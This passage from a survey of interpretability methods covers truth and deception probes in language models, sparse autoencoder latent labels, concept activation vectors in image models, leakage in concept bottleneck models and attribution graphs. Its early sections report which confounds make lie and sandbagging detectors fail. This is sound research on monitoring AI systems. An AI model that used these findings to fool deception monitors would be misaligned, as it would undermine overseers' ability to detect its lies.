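Outside the laboratory game, labels rarely coincide perfectly, but they often coincide enough for a probe to track the wrong one. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) lists properties that earlier truth and deception probes turned out to track: whether a sentence contains a negation, how probable the text is, whether the scenario is about deception, and writing style.

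von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, checked for such confusions systematically. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A lie, by their definition, is anything that contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says. At first the true and false answers had different system prompts, so a probe could succeed by recognising the persona's prompt. They then put both answers after the persona's prompt, which removed this cue.

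Three further tests set the truth against one other property at a time. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one. In the belief test, the prompt describes a persona who privately believes, say, that 7 × 6 = 13. In the compliance test, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" while the wrong one appears as "[11]". These are the AUROCs for some of the probes:

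| What the probe learned from | Persona, own prompts | Persona, same prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
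| True and false replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The compliance column resembles Jayabahu's result. A score of 0.032 means the probe almost always rated the wrong but obedient answer as more truthful than the correct one. In most training data, the true answer is also the one the model should give, so such data doesn't separate truth from compliance.

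The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They trained it on the statements used for the first row, plus a third topic and questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer. Its perfect scores on the three added tests are unsurprising, because they designed its training data to separate those properties. The 0.976 on personas is more informative, since the probe saw no personas in training. It is still a single linear direction, so the earlier probes' failures here came mostly from their marked examples. The list of confounders is probably incomplete, however, because on Gemma 4 31B the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on all three added tests but only 0.171 on personas with the same prompt.

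Al Zami and colleagues found a confusion of this kind in their own work. They subtracted a model's average activation in honest roles from its average in deceptive ones, and tested the resulting directions on cases where a model denies knowing something that it does know. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies in this set are denials of knowledge, and checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. They therefore compared only replies with the exact words "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On these, their three main directions did no better than random directions on Llama and Qwen. The directions had mostly tracked the wording of a denial. A different direction, built from questions that the model can answer and questions that nobody can, did better. It separated lies from honest replies with the same wording clearly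 in two of the four models tested, barely in one, and not at all in the other.

### Does deception need several probes?

Other work from 2026 reads similar failures as a sign that deception is not one thing. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, used Gemma 2 9B and a common recipe. The model receives a system prompt that tells it to be honest or deceptive, followed by the same factual statement in both cases, and the probe learns which prompt it was. They wrote pairs of prompts for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest replies:

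| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| General honest and deceptive prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate data | 0.721 |
| Best of the specialised probes for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should use probes matched to the kinds of deception they fear.

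Part of the advantage in the last row comes from choosing the best probe after seeing the results. The probe that scored best on half of a dataset also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance. In another test, with one generated dataset for each of the 16 kinds, the matching probe was among the top three on only 8 datasets, compared with about 3 expected by chance. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, tricks, false alarms and white lies produced very similar scores, so these names do not correspond to six separate directions.

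The training examples also have a labelling problem, so the results do not show that deception lacks a common direction either. Jayabahu points out that the same statement follows both prompts, so the labels record only the instruction in the prompt, not whether the statement is false. Changing the prompt therefore changes what the probe learns to detect, which would explain why the prompts matter so much. The general probe also flagged harmless fiction and a truthful reply about a known aircraft fault from a model playing a company spokesperson. Natarajan and colleagues themselves suspect that its direction may not represent strategic deception.

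In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) distinguished missing information from a badly chosen probe direction. They trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms. It scored 0.606, while a probe trained on the sandbagging data scored 0.869, so the activations did contain the information. They then took the activations' 100 main directions of variation and searched for a subset that transfers well. With about 14 of these directions, a probe whose weights came only from the role-play data scored 0.832. The search used labelled examples of sandbagging, so it does not provide a detector for unknown lies. But it shows that the role-play examples contained a usable signal and that ordinary training had relied on other cues.

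Directions from different settings also overlap. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared fabrications that Llama 3.1 70B produced on instruction with ones it produced unprompted. The directions for the two kinds of fabrication had a cosine similarity of 0.519, against about 0.011 for random directions. If each direction is the sum of a shared part and a perpendicular part of its own, a cosine of 0.5 means that the two parts are equally long. A deception probe trained on the unprompted cases scored 0.999 on the instructed ones, but a probe trained on the instructed cases scored only 0.918 on the unprompted ones.

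### One good probe does not prove one direction

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on whether truth has a general direction. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions, logic or fictional facts, worked well on the others, but did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. However, a single probe trained on all the kinds together did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. A general direction may therefore exist even when probes trained on one kind of truth transfer poorly to another.

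The pooled probe also doesn't show that the model has a single variable for truth. Suppose the model stores truth along $v_1$ in one setting and along a perpendicular direction $v_2$ in another, so that the activation is $\pm v_1$ in the first and $\pm v_2$ in the second. In both settings, the probe $w = v_1 + v_2$ then gives $+1$ for every true statement and $-1$ for every false one, although nothing in the model corresponds to $w$. The same doubt applies to Jayabahu's mixed probe, though less so in the middle layers, where the probe trained only on ally trials also worked on rival trials.

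Two studies of the same model define a lie in ways that can conflict. In one of Ying and colleagues' datasets, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and they count a true statement there as the lie because it goes against what the user expects. When a prompt demands wrong answers, von Klinski and colleagues count the false statement as the lie. Each team still found a single linear probe that worked across its own data. With 8,192 numbers in each activation vector, a linear probe can fit many different ways of marking the examples.

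Success in a setting left out of training is better evidence for a shared direction. The persona score of 0.976 is one case. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence, using probes trained on about 163,000 conversations from 28 families of truthful and false statements. In almost every training example, the context shows which statements are false, yet the probes also worked on lies that cannot be recognised from the text. When two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, one lying and the other honest, a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. That probe was a small neural network that read many layers and words, so its success does not imply a single direction. On politically sensitive falsehoods, though, linear probes averaged over several layers also reached at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model.

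Ying and colleagues argue that models have both general truth directions and directions specific to each kind of truth. After they removed the general directions from the activations, new probes trained on each kind of truth still worked well on that kind but fell towards chance on the others. Steering the model along the specific directions made it more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general one made it slightly less confident. A general truth direction may therefore be useful for detecting truth even if the model doesn't use it. On present evidence, wrong labels explain most of the reported failures better than the lack of a common direction does, but nobody has shown that the directions in the successful probes represent only truth.

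### Using marked examples to check a latent's label

Marked examples can also test labels that came from another source. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions and trained probes on SAE latents from Gemma 2 9B, using *sparse probing*, the method behind the test for split latents. For each dataset, they found the single latent that best separated the yes examples from the no examples and had GPT-4o label it from the text that activates it.

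Latent 50817 separated Italian items from others with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Kantamneni and colleagues count this label as incorrect. It does miss something important, because a latent that responded only to researchers' names could not pick out Italian items so well. But "Italy" may not be a complete replacement, since the latent could also fire on things the dataset does not contain, including some researchers' names. Testing this would require checking the latent on ordinary text about Italian subjects unrelated to research, and about researchers with no connection to Italy.

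A mismatch can also reveal a fault in the dataset. Latent 105150 distinguished text written by ChatGPT from text written by people with an AUROC of 0.82, although it fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. Anyone who trained an ordinary probe on this dataset and called its direction "written by AI" would have mislabelled it. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such a probe also responds most strongly to punctuation, so the SAE was convenient for finding the fault but not necessary.

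The marks that a latent is tested against can be wrong. Another latent, which appears to fire on ungrammatical sentences, scored only 0.76 on CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Many of its apparent errors were sentences that CoLA wrongly marks as grammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority disagreed with CoLA's mark on 25% of them. On these disputed sentences, the latent agreed with the majority more often than an ordinary probe trained on CoLA did. Errors in CoLA therefore explain part of the low score, which could have been mistaken for a fault in the latent or its label.

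Latent 122774 is harder to judge. It identifies the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the AUROC dropped to 0.64. The latent does not fire on the French phrase at all. "Mentions of living rooms" is therefore too broad a label, and "the English phrase 'living room'" would fit better. Whether the latent is also a poor unit depends on whether Gemma represents living rooms independently of language. If a probe trained on the English sentences also worked on the French ones, that could be evidence that Gemma does, unless the sentences shared some other cue.

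## Evidence from concept vectors in image models

A concept activation vector (CAV), like a truth probe, can track a property that merely occurs alongside the one it is named after. With images, researchers can test for this by creating pictures in which they control which properties occur together, or by editing one property of a photograph and leaving the rest unchanged.

### From a set of images to a TCAV score

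Been Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs in 2018. To build one for "striped", a researcher collects images of striped things and a random set of other images, runs both through the network, and records the activations $a$ at one layer. A linear classifier then looks for a direction $v$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$a \cdot v + b > 0 \ \text{ for striped images}, \qquad a \cdot v + b \le 0 \ \text{ for the others}$$

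The CAV is $v$. The separation is rarely perfect, and an accuracy of 80% to 95% is typical.

Testing with CAVs, or TCAV, measures whether a class depends on the concept. Let $h_k(a)$ be the network's score for class $k$, such as "zebra". The effect of a small step along the CAV, for an image $x$, is

$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(a(x) + \epsilon v) - h_k(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v$$

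The TCAV score is the share of the class's images, $X_k$, for which this effect is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score on 90 of 100 zebra images, the TCAV score is 0.9, however small the increases are.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) train 30 concept activation vectors (CAVs) for each concept, each with a different random set. They compare the scores of these CAVs with the scores of CAVs trained to separate one random set from another, which average about 0.5. A concept counts only if the difference is statistically significant.

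The vector is named after its image set, which assumes that only the stripes separate the striped images from the random ones. To check this, Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a synthetic dataset in which every image contains four shapes, and they control the colour, shape, texture and position of each one. They defined the classes as combinations such as "striped triangles", so they know which concepts an accurate network has to use.

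### When a vector carries a second concept

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV for concept $c_1$ *entangled* with $c_2$ if every image with $c_2$ scores higher along it than every image without $c_2$:

$$a^{+}_{c_2} \cdot v_{c_1} > a^{-}_{c_2} \cdot v_{c_1}$$

For example, a vector labelled "striped" may also rank red images above the rest. Few real vectors would meet this condition for every pair of images, so in practice the researchers compare concept activation vectors (CAVs) by cosine similarity.

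The experiment compared networks trained on three versions of the Elements dataset. When every combination was equally common, the concept activation vectors (CAVs) for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity was slightly positive. When red and triangle always occurred together, the two vectors were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

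This affected the TCAV scores for "striped triangles". In the first version, only stripes and triangles scored high across several layers. In the version where only triangles could be red, red also scored high, although the class does not depend on colour. That network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think the network is unlikely to use red. They attribute the high score to the triangle component of the "red" vector.

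The accuracy shows that the network does not need red, but it could still use red as extra evidence, since every red shape in training was a triangle. Striped red squares, which never occurred in training, would test this. If the network rated them closer to "striped triangles" than it rated striped blue squares, the high score for red would be correct.

The result for the third version is even weaker evidence about the network. The example images contain only combinations that occur in the dataset, so the "red" set and the "triangle" set both consist of red triangles. The two vectors are therefore trained on the same data, as the truth and prescribed-answer probes were on ally trials, and would be similar in any network.

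Vectors for colours that exclude each other had negative similarities. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the "red" vector also means "not green" and "not blue", and they attribute this to how the network encodes colours. But the choice of comparison images could produce the same result. Suppose a network represents red, green and blue along perpendicular directions $r$, $g$ and $b$ of equal length. Random images contain all three equally, so subtracting their average from that of the red images gives a vector proportional to

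$$r - \tfrac{1}{3}(r + g + b) = \tfrac{1}{3}(2r - g - b)$$

The matching vector for blue has a cosine similarity of −0.5 with this one, although the network's own directions are orthogonal. With six colours the similarity would be −0.2, and Nicolson and colleagues did find weaker negative similarities in a six-colour version of Elements.

Photographs have the same problem. In a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the vector for "sidewalk" was most similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the hedge images also showed a path or a road.

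### When a vector depends on position

A CAV is *spatially dependent* if images with the concept in one place all score higher along it than images with the concept in another place. A convolutional network's activations form a grid that roughly matches the image, with several numbers in each cell. Nicolson and colleagues therefore divide the CAV into the same cells and measure the length of each piece. Pieces with a length near zero contribute almost nothing to the TCAV score.

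For a vector trained on stripes in all positions, the lengths were even across the grid after averaging 30 CAVs. Single CAVs were uneven, in patterns that varied with the random images. When the stripes were always on the left, the vector was concentrated on the left. The researchers reproduced the effect on ImageNet by greying out the middle or the edges of striped images.

They also trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, vectors made from stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while those made from stripes on the right often scored no higher than random vectors. Both kinds of vector could be labelled "striped", but the label must include the position to explain the difference in scores.

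### When another layer has no matching vector

Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the activations of one layer into those of a later one. A CAV $v_1$ in the earlier layer and a CAV $v_2$ in the later one are *consistent* if adding either has the same effect for every input:

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

Differentiating both sides shows that the slope of $f$ must be the same at $a$ and at $a + v_1$. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires $f$ to be a linear function plus, at most, a part that repeats with period $v_1$. A ReLU function does not have this form. Adding 1 to an input of 2 raises its output by 1, but adding 1 to an input of −5 leaves it at 0, so no fixed $v_2$ matches both changes.

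In trained networks, even a $v_2$ optimised to match $v_1$ left some error. Ordinary CAVs for the same concept left more, and random vectors left the most. But the definition is strict, and two vectors can fail to meet it and still lead to the same conclusion about whether a concept matters to a class.

A more practical problem is that TCAV scores for the same concept and class can disagree between layers. In the ImageNet network, stripes raised the scores for "tiger" and "leopard" at one late layer but had no clear effect at earlier ones, although classifiers could detect stripes with over 96% accuracy at each of these layers. In Elements, the concept "cross" counted in favour of "solid red squares" at one layer and against it at the next. The negative result is expected because a cross is not a square.

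Such contradictions are a minority. On a scale from 0 (layers evenly split) to 1 (all agree), average agreement was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for 96 combinations of concept and class on ImageNet. If the eight ImageNet layers agreed only by chance, the average would be about 0.27. But 14% of the ImageNet combinations scored 0.5 or less, so at least two of their eight layers contradicted the rest.

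The name may also fit the vector better in one layer than in another. When Nicolson and colleagues generated images to match the "car" vector as strongly as possible, the images showed box-like shapes for early layers and recognisable parts of cars for later ones.

### A skin-cancer classifier

S. Yan and colleagues used CAVs with a skin-cancer classifier in 2023. Their data are not public, so Nicolson and colleagues built a similar case. They trained a network to recognise melanoma and made CAVs for 12 medical concepts, such as "irregular streaks", from images that experts had labelled. They added three possible confounders that they labelled themselves: dark corners, dark borders and rulers.

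With random images as the negative set, the classifiers for the medical concepts were right only 50% to 65% of the time. Nicolson and colleagues then used negative images that the experts had marked as lacking the feature entirely, and accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%. But this also changed what the vectors meant. The vectors for the opposite concepts "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11, while the "regular" vector had zero or negative similarity with all the remaining concepts. This pattern disappeared when the negative images were random.

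This probably happened because the two concepts shared a negative set. Both positive sets show vascular structures and the negative set shows none, so each vector partly represents "has visible vascular structures". Training a classifier to directly separate regular from irregular structures would remove that shared component.

The TCAV scores did not reveal this. With either negative set, many scores were consistent across layers, and the scores suggested that irregular features made a melanoma diagnosis more likely, as a doctor would expect. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful scores for the medical concepts. The low accuracy may mean that the network does not represent these concepts, or that 70 example images per concept were too few to find them.

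### Which faults other images can repair

If a different set of images removes a fault, the label had claimed more than the old examples could support. If the fault persists, the network itself may be the cause:

| Fault | Other images can repair it if | It remains if |
|---|---|---|
| Entanglement | The examples mixed concepts that the network can separate | The network represents both concepts along one direction |
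| Spatial dependence | The examples showed the concept in only one place | The network treats the concept differently in different places |
| Layer inconsistency | The examples for the two layers differed in content | The layers between them are non-linear |

Both causes can affect the same vector. The vector for "dark borders" was concentrated at the top of the image. When Nicolson and colleagues retrained it on randomly flipped copies of the examples, its accuracy improved, so the original examples had been biased. But the vector stayed almost as uneven, which suggests that the network itself represents dark borders unevenly.

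A third option is to keep the images and their labels but fit the vector differently. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, start from CAVs that amount to the average activation with a concept minus the average without it. If activations are sums of one direction $d_j$ per concept, the vector for concept $i$ is proportional to

$$d_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \big[P(j \mid i) - P(j \mid \text{not } i)\big]\, d_j$$

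so every correlated concept leaks in. To reduce this, they train all the vectors together with a penalty on overlap, $\|CC^\top - I\|_F^2$, where the rows of $C$ are the vectors and $I$ is the identity matrix.

They tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with a network that recognises blond hair. They stamped a date on 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others, and the network learned to rely on the stamp. They also drew a white box on 50% of the stamped images and 10% of the rest. By the formula, the "timestamp" vector contains 0.4 times the box direction. It also contains part of the direction for blond hair, which the network needs for its task.

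Subtracting the original vector from the activations made the network only slightly less dependent on the stamp and clearly less accurate on normal images. Subtracting the new vector reduced the dependence much more and did little harm to accuracy. Both tests used the same network, images and name, so the original vector was a poor unit for "timestamp" and the network contained a better one.

The evidence for real concepts is weaker. A layer with many more dimensions than concepts always has room for perpendicular vectors, so the lack of overlap doesn't show that the vectors represent the right concepts. Most of the new vectors detected their concepts about as well as the originals, though detection got worse for "young" and better for "pale skin". But the test faces had the same correlations as the training faces, so a "necktie" vector that partly tracked men could still score well. In an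 image generator, the original necktie vector also added a moustache and eyeglasses, while the new one added only the tie, but this comparison is based on a few example images.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* has built-in named units. An encoder turns an image into one value per concept, such as "black wings", and a predictor uses only those values to choose a class, such as a bird species. Training usually minimises a weighted sum of the concept and class errors. *Leakage* occurs when a concept's value carries information that its name does not cover.

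Suppose the right answer is "yes" whenever concept 1 or concept 2 is present, and each is independently present half the time. The encoder's unit for concept 1 has a value of 0.9 when concept 1 is present, 0.4 when only concept 2 is present, and 0.1 when neither is. A cut-off of 0.5 always correctly identifies whether concept 1 is present, but the same unit also gives the final answer if the cut-off is 0.25.

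Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found this kind of extra structure in trained models. Their score for concept $i$ is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $\hat{c}_i$ is the model's value for the concept, $c_i$ is the true value, and $y$ is the answer. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and $H(y)$ is the information needed to specify the answer. In the example, the true concept supplies 38% of that information and the model's value supplies all of it, so the score is 0.62. Oikarinen and colleagues' framework covers bottleneck neurons, but a formula such as F1, which first rounds activity to yes or no, would give this unit a perfect score.

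To test whether the predictor uses information beyond the named concepts, researchers replace the model's concept values with the true ones and leave the predictor unchanged. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both identified nearly every concept and class in a set of synthetic 3D shapes. After the replacement, one model still matched the accuracy of a predictor trained on the true values, and the other fell 67 percentage points short. In two more pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy, the model whose concept values leaked more extra information fell short by 30 points in one pair and 14 in the other.

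The names in these models correctly indicate whether a concept is present, but the concept's value also conveys information that the name doesn't cover. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. If no concept records whether the cancer has spread, the value for "tumour grade" may carry that information. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the information about spread that the predictor receives.

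Rounding the values to yes or no removes most of the capacity for leakage, and training the encoder separately means that leakage is no longer rewarded. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that weaker leakage remains even with yes-or-no concepts, so rounding alone may not be enough.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is often necessary because concept lists are rarely complete. A model whose list lacks "scales", for example, will struggle to recognise reptiles unless it gets that information some other way. The paper also argues that claims that leakage makes models "uninterpretable" can't be tested without defining the word. It proposes training models to stay accurate when someone supplies the true concepts.

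That would make corrections safer, but the names would still be incomplete. Parisini and colleagues point out that in an ordinary bottleneck model, a sharp drop after replacement proves leakage, but a good result does not rule it out. In models that represent each concept by a whole vector, those with more leakage can respond better to corrections. A leaky unit may therefore be useful to a doctor even if its label misstates the information it gives the predictor.

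### Naming first or finding units first

With CAVs and bottleneck models, researchers start with a name and look for a unit to fit it. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) argues that concepts chosen in advance may miss how the data vary or be hard for the image encoder to distinguish. Its method first trains an SAE, then uses language models to propose names from descriptions of the images that score highest on each latent.

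This order avoids fitting the network's activations to a preset list, but confounding can return at the naming stage. If the top images for a latent all show webbed feet and water, both "webbed feet" and "water" fit as names. The language models in *Concepts from Representations* give high scores only to names that help with classification and do not describe the background. If the latent responds to water, the correct name will not score highly because it describes the background.

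*ConceptScope* (2025) uses SAEs to find biases in image datasets. It has GPT-4o describe each latent but does not use the descriptions to sort the latents into categories, so a wrong description would not affect the sorting. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) names latents using the space that CLIP shares between images and text, and detected 140 valid concepts in one SAE. The lack of a name does not prove that a latent is a bad unit, and neither does an explainer's verdict of "Uninterpretable".

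Known concepts can be used to check units found without names. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) withheld the names of object classes from training, then looked for the single unit that best predicted each class. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent picked out toilets, but the best component from principal component analysis (PCA), an older method, had no obvious meaning. The class and the images were the same for both methods, so the fault in the PCA case was in the unit. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, another older method, also found toilets, so SAEs are not the only source of good units.

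Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, use the named directions of a bottleneck model as a partial reference for SAEs. They measured how much of those directions could be rebuilt by adding latent directions with positive weights. For one network on ImageNet, a trained SAE rebuilt 1% and a random one 87%, because random directions are spread so widely that they can be combined into almost any other direction. Yet the trained SAE's activity explained 77% of the variation in the named concepts' values, against 27% for the random one. Rebuilding a named direction from latents is therefore no evidence that the SAE found the concept.

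Editing images gives a more direct test of a latent's name. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) first match up to three latents to each attribute that people have marked in bird photographs. They count the attribute as detected if any of those latents fires. This rule works when each latent covers different cases of the concept. It doesn't work for their own example, in which "striped belly" is split into a latent for stripes and one for bellies, because both would have to fire.

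They then have an image generator change one attribute, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, while keeping the bird and the background the same. The latents for "spotted" should start firing and those for "solid" should stop. If $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ are the average changes in firing for the added and the removed attribute, the score is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

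A latent that really tracks a species with a spotted breast could match the photographs well and still fail this test. In TopK SAEs, the match with the photographs improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but the editing score peaked early and then fell sharply. Many of the matched names in the larger dictionaries were therefore probably wrong, although gaps in a latent's firing or poor edits would also lower the score. Klotz and colleagues checked the edits with a classifier and by hand.

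Linear probes trained on each bird attribute matched the attributes much better than any SAE did. The image encoder's output therefore contains information about these attributes that the SAEs did not isolate in one or a few latents, and relabeling the latents would not isolate it.

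## Evidence from circuits

A circuit explanation describes how units affect one another, which a label for a single unit does not. For example, it might include a unit for "Texas" that activates a unit that makes a language model output "Austin". If a researcher switches off the "Texas" unit and the model still outputs "Austin", the unit or its label may be wrong, but both may also be right and only the connection wrong.

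### Building an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* is a diagram that shows, for one prompt, which units influenced which other units and the output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A language model's neurons sit in blocks called MLPs, usually one per layer. Each block reads the *residual stream*, the vector that passes from layer to layer at each token's position, and adds its output to it. The units of the graph are latents of a *cross-layer transcoder*, which learns to reproduce the outputs of all these blocks. A latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and of every later one:

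$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ lists the activities of the latents at layer $\ell'$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstructed output of block $\ell$. Replacing the blocks with these reconstructions gives a *replacement model*. The replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. These prompts excluded any that the original model got wrong or that were easy for it.

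That is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They add the transcoder's error back at every layer and position. They also hold fixed the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the scaling factors that normalise the activations. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute it in the same way.

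With attention and scaling fixed, the influences on a latent simply add up. If latent $s$ has activity $a_s$ and the weight from $s$ to $t$ is $w_{s \to t}$, the connection's strength and the total input to $t$ are

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

A latent with an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 adds 2 to the next latent's input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a pruning step keeps only the nodes with the most influence on the output. The default settings remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and lose about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

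An *error node* represents the part of a block's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce at one position. It can influence later nodes, but it has no inputs and no label, so tracing stops there. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led the model to refuse.

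The last step is to group latents into *supernodes* and name them. In one prompt, the model has to finish the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group", and three latents fire on "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this task, and the three latents have the same effects, so Ameisen and colleagues grouped them into one supernode. They grouped latents by hand because no automatic method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. They based the names on the text that activates each latent, the tokens it promotes and the latents it connects to.

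### Four possible faults in one graph

Their graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the final digit and for the approximate size of the sum. On the final-digit path, latents named "_6" and "_9" activate a supernode named "_6 + _9", which promotes answers ending in 5. Each part of this account could be wrong:

| Part | Possible fault | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The latents fire for any sum ending in 5 | Change the problem to 37+58, which should silence them if the name is right |
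| Grouping | The supernode mixes latents with different effects | Suppress its latents one at a time and compare the effects |
| Connection | The "_6" latents do not drive the "_6 + _9" latents | Suppress the "_6" latents and see whether the others weaken |
| Unit | The latents hold only part of what the model uses to find the final digit | Swap in the activity of latents for "_6 + _8", which should change the answer to 94 |

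The label is the easiest part of an interpretation to check. Working only from text examples, Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a "_6 + _9" latent for one that represents a sum ending in 5, because of what came next in the text. They found the mistake by plotting each latent's activity over all 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt the broader name. Suppose a latent's input is a sum of one term for each number, $f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y)$. Then

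$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

If the latent fires for both 1+4 and 2+3, at least one term on the right must also exceed the latent's threshold, so the latent also fires for 1+3 or 2+4. A latent that takes the two numbers directly as input therefore cannot detect "sum = 5" in general. The model needs an intermediate step, such as the "_6 + _9" latents, before it can represent the sum.

Reversing the sign of the "_6" latents' activity suppressed the "_6 + _9" latents and the later latents for sums ending in 5, but left the path for approximate size mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the final digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing "_9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports these connections but doesn't show exactly what the remaining latents compute.

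The grouping and the units were tested less thoroughly, because Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole supernodes at once. In such a test, a few strong latents can hide that the rest do nothing. Their graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has a supernode with a latent that fires more strongly on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". They included it because only its response to the name matters on this prompt. The supernode's name can therefore fit the latent on this prompt without being an accurate general label for it.

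Their interventions also favour the graph. They tried several ranges of layers and usually reported the one with the largest effect. They also kept the attention patterns fixed, as the graph does, so these tests could not detect an influence that works by changing attention. In a broader check, they compared one latent's influence on another in the graph with the effect of switching the first latent off in the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they disturbed the corrected replacement model and the original in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged more and more in later layers. A prediction about a distant node can therefore fail even if every unit and label is right.

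Inactive latents can cause failures too. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for well-known people suppress latents for "can't answer". The model answers partly because the "can't answer" latents are inactive, but a graph of active latents leaves them out. Splitting also makes supernodes hard to reuse on new prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that the model completes with "during", and no single latent was active on all of them.

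### Automating the names

Annotating one graph by hand can take an hour or two. Three projects from 2026 automate the work, each using a different kind of evidence to group parts of the graph.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) have GPT-5 mini describe each latent from five activating passages and the tokens it promotes or suppresses, then sort the descriptions into named supernodes. They test this on 15 graphs for Gemma 2 2B that people had already annotated. In one test, a judge model reads a supernode's description and picks the supernode's member from ten latent descriptions. In the other, it picks which five of ten passages activate the supernode's latents.

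| Supernodes | Finding the latent | Finding the passages |
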